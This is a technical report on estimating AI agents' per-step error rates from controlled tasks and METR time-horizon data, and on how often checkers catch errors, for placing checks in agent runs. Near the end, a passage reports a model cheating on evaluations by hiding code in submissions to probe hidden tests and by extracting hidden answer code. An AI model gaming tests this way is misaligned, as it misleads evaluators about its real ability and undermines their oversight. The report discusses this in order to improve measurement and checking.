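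In Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, a separate model call makes each move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Its prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The reply gives the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. Solving the puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

Because the strategy is fixed, a program can work out the correct position before any move. Meyerson and colleagues could therefore estimate e without having the model solve the whole puzzle. They picked moves at random, gave the model the correct position before each one, and counted the wrong replies. This measures e as defined, and the calls can run in parallel. In their tests, the error rate differed between models but stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

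They used the estimate to decide how much redundancy the full run needed. MAKER asks for several answers to each move and accepts the first answer that is v votes ahead of any other. If all the wrong answers to a move agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^v)

and it has to win on every move. At e = 0.1%, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model gpt-4.1-mini and calculated that it needed a lead of three for a 95% chance. Working backwards, their estimate of e must have been between 0.02% and 0.36%. The full run then finished without an error.

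The error rate is flat partly because the design doesn't let a conversation build up, so a late move differs from an early one only in where the disks are. A single e can therefore describe the whole run, provided that a short prompt can hold everything needed for the next step. For the invoice agent, that might be the current spreadsheet and the next invoice, but a coding agent's later steps may depend on a detail it read 40 steps earlier.

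An average over a random sample can also hide a few very difficult steps. Two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 sampled moves never got the same move wrong. That is weak evidence of independence, because independent errors at e = 0.1% would have only a 1% chance of producing a shared error. The full run gave better evidence. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. They were both wrong much more often when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

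The worst case was move 10,241, which took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2 and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The model often misread the list the same way when it tried again. Long replies were also more likely to be wrong, and about one in ten replies of more than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Discarding long replies and badly formatted ones removed many of the shared errors.

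*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes a formula for uneven errors like these. A few key tokens (the small chunks of text that a model produces one by one) have a high error rate and the rest have a low one. If m of the n tokens are key tokens, the chance of a correct result is

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)^m × (1 − e_non)^(n − m)

A 1,000-step task with an average error rate of 0.1% per step succeeds on 37% of first attempts if every step is equally likely to fail. If one step fails half the time and the others fail 0.05% of the time, the average is the same, but 30% of first attempts succeed. The two cases differ more when a step is retried. A retry fixes almost any error in the first case, while in the second the difficult step fails again half the time. A random sample of 100 steps would miss that step nine times out of ten.

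### Does length alone raise the error rate?

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the baseline formula directly on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models had to repeat one operation N times within a single reply, without tools. The tasks were to shift each letter of a string to the next one in the alphabet, add two N-digit numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics with simple multiplication rules. The study usually tested 100 problems at each length, ten to a prompt, and scored each answer only as a whole.

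The baseline failed for all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed close to 100% on short problems and then fell faster than a constant rate allows. Hou and colleagues fitted the curve

success rate = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1))

where β₀ is the error rate at the start and α is the factor by which it grows with each extra position. If α is 1, this is the baseline. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Other curves with two parameters fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but they agreed to within 15% on the length at which half of the answers are right.

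| Model | Letters, 13-letter alphabet: length at 50% success | Addition: number of digits at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

Grok 4 did better than Claude 4 Sonnet on letters and much worse on addition, so the error rate depends on the combination of model and task even for these trivial operations.

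A constant error rate fitted at one length can be badly wrong at another. Suppose a developer finds the length at which half the answers are right and fits a constant e to it. At half that length, the constant rate predicts 71% success, while the fitted curves give between 73% and 89%. At twice that length, it predicts 25%, while the curves give between almost 0% and 18%.

Because Hou and colleagues didn't score individual positions, the curves don't show where in an answer the errors occurred. The error rate may rise as the answer goes on, or a longer problem may make every position harder, including the first. Any hazard inferred from task-length curves has the same ambiguity.

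If the error rate rises with length, splitting a long problem should help, and on the Pauli task it did. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. With a constant error rate e per step, splitting a problem of N steps in half would not change the chance of success, because (1 − e)^(N/2) squared is (1 − e)^N. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because, even when every part was right, it combined them wrongly in 18% to 24% of cases.

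Frequent checks have an extra advantage if the agent starts with a fresh context after each one, because shorter stretches between checks then have a lower error rate. The cost formula omits this advantage because it assumes that spacing affects only how much work a rollback wastes.

Nobody has settled why the rate rises. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that small errors in the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token, add up until they pass a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a range of repetitive tasks, with some exceptions. Hou and colleagues use a model borrowed from physics, in which errors at different positions affect each other, but they present it only as a description of the data.

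### Which part of a step gets worse?

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, processed 400 records one by one and saw all its earlier answers. For each record it wrote a running count, copied a code in capital letters and added two numbers. If the code had come up before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval did 20 runs on each of two machines.

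On the first machine, the error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The error rates for copying the code and adding the numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%, and the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The second machine gave similar results.

Most of the increase came from steps that depended on distant information. Duplicates of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to spot late in the run. The late errors mostly involved duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier, or new records that the model took for old ones. The model made the second kind of error once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Serval also recalculated the error rate using only steps with no earlier error of any kind, and it still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, but they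 suggest that self-conditioning isn't the whole explanation.

The drift would make little difference to check placement here. Adding the duplicate and processing errors gives an e of about 0.6% in the first half and 1.5% in the second. With perfect checks that cost as much as a step, the best spacing falls from twelve steps to eight, but checking every nine steps throughout costs less than 1% more than the best spacing in either half. A single e would be good enough in this case, as long as it was estimated from whole runs and not just their first few steps.

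Extra text in the prompt had a much larger effect. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, although it had never failed without the text. Serval also replaced the count in the model's history with a number that was ten too high, and all 20 runs carried on from the wrong number, which is direct evidence for the assumption that an error persists until something corrects it. Stating the correct count before each message kept it right in all 20 runs despite the irrelevant text, while 15 of 20 runs failed without the reminder. But the reminder came from a program that knew the answer, which a real agent may not have. Adding a memory or search feature to an agent may change e, so a developer who does this should measure it again.

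From step 173 onwards, larger models had lower error rates for duplicates: 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for 14 billion and about 0.05% for 32 billion, although the last figure comes from only two errors. The largest model's runs varied a lot. Counting errors of any kind, five of its 20 runs failed within 25 steps and six never failed, so an average e would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

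### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement between these experiments comes from what the model can see when it takes a step.

| Setting | What the model sees | Error rate | Is one e enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, ordinary history (Sinha and colleagues) | Whole conversation, including its mistakes | Rises | No |
| Running total, corrected history, models above 200 billion parameters | Whole conversation without mistakes | Almost flat to turn 100 | Yes, over that range |
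| Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | Rules and current position | Flat on average | Yes, apart from a few difficult steps |
| One long reply (Hou and colleagues) | Everything it has written so far | Rises with length | Only for tasks of similar length |
| Record processing (Serval) | Whole conversation, including its mistakes | Rises for steps that need distant information | Roughly, if measured over the whole run |

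None of the five includes self-correction. In the running-total task, a run fails at the first mistake, even if the model later returns to the right total. Real agents often repair their own errors, so an error rate from a controlled task includes some errors that an agent might have fixed.

None of these models could use tools either. An agent with a Python interpreter would add up a thousand numbers in one call and make none of the errors that Sinha and colleagues counted. Its mistakes would be in writing the code, choosing the file or reading the result. Tools also give feedback, such as an error message when a command fails.

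### How far toy steps resemble agent steps

The controlled tasks leave out much of what goes wrong in real work. Sinha et al. and Meyerson et al. gave the model the plan, but real runs often fail because the plan is bad. The controlled tasks also have one right answer per step, while an agent can often reach its goal in several ways. These differences probably explain much of the gap between MAKER's error rate of less than 0.4% and the 4.5% estimated earlier for customer-service agents on tau2-bench.

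Real steps also differ in importance. Wang and colleagues describe a 22-minute run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An average error rate over all 98 would give little information about the risk in those two. The controlled tasks also have a fixed number of steps, whereas mistakes make real runs longer.

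The toy tasks are therefore more useful for learning what makes e rise than for estimating its value. A developer could adapt the sampling method to real agents by restarting the agent from random early and late points in successful runs, with its original context, and scoring the next step. A higher error rate at the late points would show that e rises during a run. Someone would still have to judge the steps that have no single right answer, and a restart doesn't always reproduce the original run. Successful runs also come from easier tasks on average, so the estimate of e would probably be too low.

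Sinha and colleagues, Meyerson and colleagues and Hou and colleagues all tested models from 2025, and Serval's 2026 experiments used the Qwen3 family from the same year. These models are old by now, and error rates were already changing quickly in 2025. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. At a constant error rate, that would mean errors in about 0.01% of look-ups for GPT-5 and 0.19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

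Newer tests suggest that the effect of length persists. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested open-weight models on long record-processing tasks. The best, a DeepSeek model, fell from 91% accuracy on inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 55% at 128,000. At the longer length it scored 96% on arithmetic but 26% on transforming tables, and it completed 41 of 240 tasks without error. More recent step-level data, from modular-arithmetic chains run on GPT-6 Astra, are mainly relevant to how exact an estimate of e has to be.

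## Can an error rate be read off success rates at different task lengths?

Step labels and toy tasks both require a verdict on every step. Many developers have only a verdict on each finished task, but that is enough for a rough estimate of e. Solving the baseline formula for the toy tasks, which assumes a constant e, gives for a task of N steps

e = 1 − (success rate)^(1/N)

The customer-service runs from tau2-bench allow a comparison because annotators also labelled their steps. The agents succeeded in 126 of 250 runs (50.4%), averaging 14.2 steps per run. The formula gives e = 4.7%, close to the 4.5% estimated earlier from the labels. The agreement proves little, because both calculations start from the same 124 failures and spread them over similar numbers of steps, but the formula doesn't require annotators to label the steps.

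A single success rate can't show whether e changes during a run, but comparing success rates on short and long tasks might. METR, a research non-profit, has published a large collection of these rates. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether these figures mean that agents fail at a steady rate or become more reliable as a run continues.

### METR's tasks and Ord's half-life

METR gives AI agents software tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and a model typically gets eight attempts at a task. To find the length of a task, METR has software engineers, usually about four, attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this didn't produce a usable time for 29% of the 228 tasks, so METR relies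 on expert estimates for those.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon, and it is unrelated to the hazard h(t) defined earlier. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was 11 hours 59 minutes in Alexander Barry's March analysis for METR (2026).

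In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon measures how much human labour the agent can replace. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the model can work on its own for 12 hours, because the agent may need much more or much less time to do the work.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. In the model of Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, so

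success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. It doesn't matter how finely one divides the chain, because one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row. This is the constant-rate baseline with human-minutes in place of steps.

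If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR originally estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried the same exponential model on 50 computational mathematics problems, measuring each problem's length by its five fastest human solutions. They grouped the problems into bins. Across 22 model configurations, the curve explained a median of 92% of the variation between bins, which they call moderate support. Binning averages away the differences between individual problems, and the dispute is mainly about those differences.

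### From human-minutes to agent steps

With a constant hazard, a 12-hour horizon converts easily. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, and ln 2 / 720 is 0.00096, or about a 0.1% chance of failure per human-minute. If one agent step does the work of m human-minutes, the error rate per step is

e = 1 − 2^(−m/h)

The horizon curve does not determine m, so anyone using this formula has to choose a value for it. The table shows how much the results depend on that value, assuming perfect checks that each cost as much as a step.

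| Assumed steps per human-minute | Human work per step (m) | Error rate per step (e) | Best spacing of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 seconds | 0.024% | 64 steps |
| 1 | 1 minute | 0.096% | 32 steps |
| 0.2 | 5 minutes | 0.48% | 14 steps |

A developer can estimate m by timing a person on a few tasks and counting the agent's steps on the same tasks, using only successful runs because mistakes make runs longer. This m is only an average. An agent might write a 300-line script in one step, which would take a person several hours, and then take twenty steps to fix an installation problem that a person would have solved in five minutes.

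The converted rate also includes only errors that the agent didn't repair, because a task with a repaired error still counts as a success. It is therefore too low to use as the error rate for a check that runs after every step.

Other failures don't come from a mistake at a particular step. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on one correct mathematical idea, and an agent that never has the idea fails however carefully it works. The conversion spreads such failures evenly over the steps, and it would do the same with failures caused by the garbled task descriptions in Who&When.

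The 0.1% applies only to METR's mix of tasks. The same METR (2026) note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software and research. At one step per human-minute, horizons that short would raise e from 0.1% to between 4% and 9%.

### Evidence for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026), who analyses the METR data with methods from medical survival statistics, allowed the hazard to change with task length. The Weibull curve does this with one extra number, the shape parameter κ:

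success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard falls as t grows if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Every AI model that Hamilton fitted had a κ below 1. The strongest had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people attempting the same tasks had a κ of about 0.37. Newer models had a much lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

Hamilton's interpretation is that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas an AI agent keeps making occasional errors throughout. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, with most agents near 0.6.

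If hazards really fell during a run, checks should start close together and get farther apart. With a 12-hour horizon and κ = 0.6, the hazard would be 0.32% per human-minute after ten minutes and 0.08% after six hours. At one step per human-minute, the best spacing would grow from about 17 steps to about 36.

The choice of curve matters most for short stretches of work, which are what a placement model deals with. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the constant hazard gives a failure rate of 0.5% on a five-minute task, and the Weibull curve gives 3.5%. METR's tasks aren't enough to show which curve is right for such short work. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven. Yet according to Ord, the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.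 Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Hamilton also warned that task length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in these data. A task that takes a person eight hours is usually harder than a one-hour task, or at least different. Success rates at different lengths therefore come from different tasks, and nobody has observed the risk of error rising or falling as an agent works through a single task.

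### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of 4 hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and the hazard is constant within each group.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Constant hazard fitted at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 50% | 71% | 74% |
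| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0% | 13% | 0.8% |

An analyst who saw only the column for all tasks would see success decline much more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. A Weibull curve through the 30-minute and 4-hour values has a κ of 0.67, close to Ord's typical value for AI agents. Hard tasks contribute fewer and fewer successes as length increases, until 99% of the successes on 4-hour tasks come from easy ones. This slows the decline even though no agent in the example becomes more reliable as it works.

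The two explanations call for different spacing between checks. If the hazard falls during every run, the spacing should widen as the run continues. If the tasks differ and each has a constant hazard, checks should be evenly spaced within a run, at an interval that depends on the task. At one step per human-minute and with c = 1, that interval is about 6 steps on the hard tasks and 18 on the easy ones.

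Demographers have known about this effect for decades. In a population of frail and robust people, the death rate falls because the frail die first. Ord raised the effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026), a November preprint unrelated to the cost formula of Zhao, Guo and colleagues, gives a proof. It assumes that every task has a Weibull curve with the same κ, that tasks differ in difficulty, and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

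Under those assumptions, a pooled curve with a fitted κ of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own κ is 0.6 or higher, including 1 (a constant hazard) and 2 (a steeply rising hazard). The same holds for METR's logistic curve, with β in place of the fitted κ. The curve therefore gives a lower limit on κ within a task but no upper limit, and adding more tasks would not change this. When Ruiqi Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the pooled data gave a fitted κ of 0.53.

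The proof also shows that a constant hazard within each task is compatible with METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 meets this condition, since the slope Ruiqi Zhao estimates for it implies an 80% horizon of about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

### What a second run of the same task adds

METR runs most tasks several times with each model, and how often those runs agree provides information that the curve lacks. In the example, two runs both succeed on 71% of the easy 1-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 38% overall. If all 1-hour tasks were equally hard, with the same 55% single-run success rate, two runs would both succeed only 30% of the time.

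The 38% is also exactly the single-run success rate on 2-hour tasks. This holds for any mixture of constant hazards. On one task, two successes have probability 2^(−t/h) squared, which is 2^(−2t/h), the chance of one success on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. For a Weibull curve, squaring gives

(2^(−(t/h)^κ))² = 2^(−(2^(1/κ) × t/h)^κ)

Succeeding twice on a task of length t is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task 2^(1/κ) times as long. This multiple is 2 for a constant hazard, 1.41 for a rising hazard with κ = 2, and 3.2 for a falling hazard with κ = 0.6. Averaging over easy and hard tasks doesn't change the multiple if the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Ruiqi Zhao reports the exponent 1/κ, which I will call the shift. It is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a rising hazard and above 1 for a falling one.

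Runs by one model on the same task usually all pass or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and METR's fitted curve were right, about 60% of these sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% actually are. This high agreement makes the shift small. If every task were either always or never solved, two runs would both succeed as often as one does, and the shift would be zero.

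Ruiqi Zhao used METR's two public data releases to estimate the shift. The older release, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks, and the newer one, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. They share 155 tasks and some runs, so they aren't independent tests. The analysis covers 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer one. It treats models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes as frontier models.

METR's repeated runs don't support a falling hazard. In more than 600 combinations of model and analysis choices, no 95% interval for the shift lay entirely above 1. The runs don't disprove a falling hazard either, because many of the intervals include 1.

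For the frontier models, most intervals lay entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard.

| Runs and tasks compared | Older release: frontier models with the interval below 1 | Newer release: frontier models with the interval below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
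| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

Pairs from different batches matter because runs launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server, and fail together. This raises their agreement and can be mistaken for a rising hazard. With only pairs from different batches, GPT-5's shift in the older release was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Two successes at one length were about as likely as one success on a task 1.2 times as long. Under a constant hazard, the task would have to be twice as long.

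The newer release gives a weaker result because the result depends on where the human times came from. With only the measured times, or only the estimated ones, no frontier model's interval lies below 1. Dropping tasks widens the intervals, but that may not fully explain the change. The median shift over all the models that could be analysed was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times. Ruiqi Zhao suggests errors in the human times and the mix of tasks as possible causes but establishes neither. METR (2026) reported when it released the larger suite that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

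### What the repeated-run estimate takes for granted

The estimate assumes that runs are independent given the task. In the older release, the correlation between runs would have to be at least 0.57 to bring any frontier model's shift up to 1. The measured excess correlation within batches was 0.17, but its interval runs from −0.43 to 0.82, so the data can't exclude a correlation of 0.57. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of faults shared within a batch, but not of faults common to all batches.

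Difficulty must also vary by the same amount at every length. If METR's long tasks vary more in difficulty than its short ones, the shift no longer measures κ. The researchers' choice of which tasks to rerun must also not depend on difficulty. In one of Ruiqi Zhao's constructed examples, selecting tasks by difficulty moved the estimated shift from 1 to 1.73. The estimator also assumes that success follows METR's logistic curve as task length changes. Another result in the paper drops the assumption of a Weibull hazard but still needs the logistic curve.

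The estimate describes what happens inside a run only if we also assume that a 2-hour task behaves like a 1-hour task continued for another hour. METR never observes a task at two lengths, so its data can't test this assumption. Without it, a shift below 1 may mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. The agents' error rate per step might then be constant throughout each run.

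The paper is a single-author preprint, and its intervals are not corrected for the many comparisons. The author discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting, and reports having checked the proofs and results. The central argument about mixtures rests on well-established results and is easy to verify, as the two-group example shows, but the case for a rising hazard is much more fragile.

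One remedy, which Ruiqi Zhao also recommends, is to observe the same task at several lengths. In the invoice workflow, a developer could run the agent 50 times and check the work after step 8, the halfway point, and again at the end. If 35 runs were correct after step 8 and 20 of those were still correct at the end, the error rate would be 4.4% per step in the first half and 6.8% in the second. This method needs a reliable halfway check, and 50 runs leave a wide margin of error, but it compares the agent with itself on the same work. It is also closer to the experiments that score every step directly, where the error rate rose mainly when the model had to work from a long history.

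### How much the horizon itself can move

The per-step rate can't be more accurate than the horizon it comes from. Barry found that reasonable changes to the analysis considerably change Opus 4.6's horizon, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. Better results can even lower the estimated horizon. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow to fit occasional failures on easy tasks.

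About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving those out cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Noise tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the times of tasks with the longest recorded times. To correct for this, Barry added artificial noise to the data, measured how far the horizon moved, and extrapolated back to no noise, which gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and Ruiqi Zhao shows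 that it over-corrects if true times scatter around the recorded ones rather than recorded times around the true ones.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether human time is the right scale for a hazard. They let the difficulty of a task for AI models be any increasing function of human time. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A constant hazard can't produce that flat stretch, since an agent with a 4-minute half-life would succeed on 71% of 2-minute tasks but only 0.6% of 30-minute tasks. On held-out tasks, their curves predicted success better than the METR-style baseline on all 12 measures, mostly thanks to models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the conversion to e is therefore least reliable on short tasks, where failures are not proportional to human-minutes.

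Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this strongly affects the 80% horizon. Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, and at 0.8 minutes for a random task, which may be much harder than average. METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

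Barry and Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks, because the fit uses every attempt at every length. Moss accepted that it was wrong to equate METR's figure with the figure for a task of average difficulty, but doubted that it matched the random-task figure either. Barry's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss's horizons were so short because the analysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. A placement model needs the random-task figure if the developer can't tell in advance which tasks are hard.

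Newer models sometimes cheat on the tasks, and better curve-fitting can't determine how to count those attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

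| Model and treatment | 50% horizon | e at one step per human-minute | Best spacing (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, standard analysis | 12.0 hours | 0.10% | 32 steps |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 0.16% | 24 steps |
| Opus 4.6, adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 0.15% | 25 steps |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only and adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 0.22% | 21 steps |
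| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 0.10% | 31 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 0.016% | 78 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | under 0.005% | over 150 steps |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts instead leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which widens the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

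Counting cheating as success would be a mistake when placing checks, since the developer wants the work done. But counting it as ordinary failure doesn't fit the cost formula either, because the formula assumes that checks catch errors and that a retry will probably succeed. An agent that has fooled one test may fool the next in the same way. Cheating therefore needs its own rate and its own kind of check, one that examines how the agent reached the result.

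## How many errors does a checker catch, and how often does it reject sound work?

To measure how often a check catches errors (d) and how often it rejects sound work (f), a developer needs cases where the right verdict is known. Researchers get these by having people label real runs, by planting faults in correct runs, or by auditing a judge that a company already uses. Reported values of d range from 0% to 100%, depending on the checker, the kind of error and the method.

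### Counting the four outcomes

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested Qwen2.5 14B, a small language model by current standards, as a judge of customer-support runs. In one setup, the judge had to decide whether a run was faulty from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 184 | 116 | 300 |
| Sound runs | 33 | 67 | 100 |

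Each row gives one of the rates a placement model needs. The judge rejected 184 of 300 faulty runs, so d is 61%. It also rejected 33 of 100 sound runs, so f is 33%. The first column gives the precision, which is 85% because 184 of the 217 rejections were justified.

The precision is this high mainly because three quarters of the test runs were faulty. If only 100 of 2,000 runs (5%) were faulty, a judge with the same d and f would reject 61 of those and 627 of the 1,900 sound runs, and its precision would be 9%.

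Some papers publish only precision and recall (another name for d). To recover f from these, one also needs s, the share of faulty cases in the test set:

f = d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − precision)/precision

With a recall of 61% and a precision of 85%, s = 75% gives the correct f of 33%, while s = 5% would give 0.6%. A developer whose own traffic has s = 5%, and who assumed that the test set resembled it, would expect the judge to reject about one sound run in 170, when it actually rejects one in three.

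F1, a common average of precision and recall, has the same weakness. Mohammadi also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which rejected 397 of the 400 runs, including every sound one. Its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the judge in the table.

### Agreement with human labels

Fan and colleagues had 20 models label every step of the 1,000 AgentProcessBench runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, while the weakest, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, matched them on 35.3%.

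The published averages imply that about 63% of steps are correct, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63% while catching no errors. Eight of the 20 models scored lower than that. On the function-calling tasks from BFCL, where about 77% of steps are correct, 17 of the 20 scored lower than such a judge would.

Even when a checker scores well, d can vary widely. On tau2-bench's customer-service tasks, about 30% of steps are wrong, and the best model mislabelled 16.6% of steps. If all of these were wrong steps that it accepted, d would be 45% and f would be zero. If they were all sound steps that it rejected, d would be 100% and f would be 24%. Fan and colleagues don't state the two rates in the text, but they report that the best proprietary model and the best open one both label too many steps as correct, so the true d is probably well below 100%. Some of the mislabelled steps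 do no harm, because the models often labelled neutral steps as correct, and a placement model accepts both.

Because of the propagation rule, a judge that notices one mistake can be credited with a dozen correct step judgments. Fan and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model picked the same first wrong step as the annotators, or agreed that there was none. The models' rates ranged from 37.5% to 65.8%.

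Judges did worse on the longest quarter of runs in each task set, where agreement on step labels fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and agreement on the first wrong step fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Some of the second drop is expected, since a longer run has more steps to choose from. But the placement formulas assume that d is the same throughout a run, and these results suggest that it falls as the judge has more to read. The errors that the models overlooked included small factual slips in long messages and failed actions that the agent repeated without changing anything.

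A check during a live run also has less information than these judges had. Their prompt contained the complete run, along with an instruction to avoid hindsight. An error message at step 9 can reveal a mistake at step 8, but a check that runs right after step 8 won't have that message. A live check's d could therefore be lower.

### Planted faults and paired discrimination

Mohammadi avoided human labels by constructing the runs. A script simulates a support agent that handles refund requests correctly in six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A second program changes one step and replays the run, which produces a faulty run whose error and its location are known, and leaves the correct original for comparison. The judge gives one verdict on all six steps, so its d and f describe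 a check at the end of a short stretch of steps. A placement model needs these values if checks don't follow every step.

Each of the six kinds of fault has 50 runs. Four kinds leave the reply unchanged. For instance, the agent may skip the eligibility check and still refund the right amount. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect such a fault, yet it rejected 34% to 76% of the runs with these four kinds of fault.

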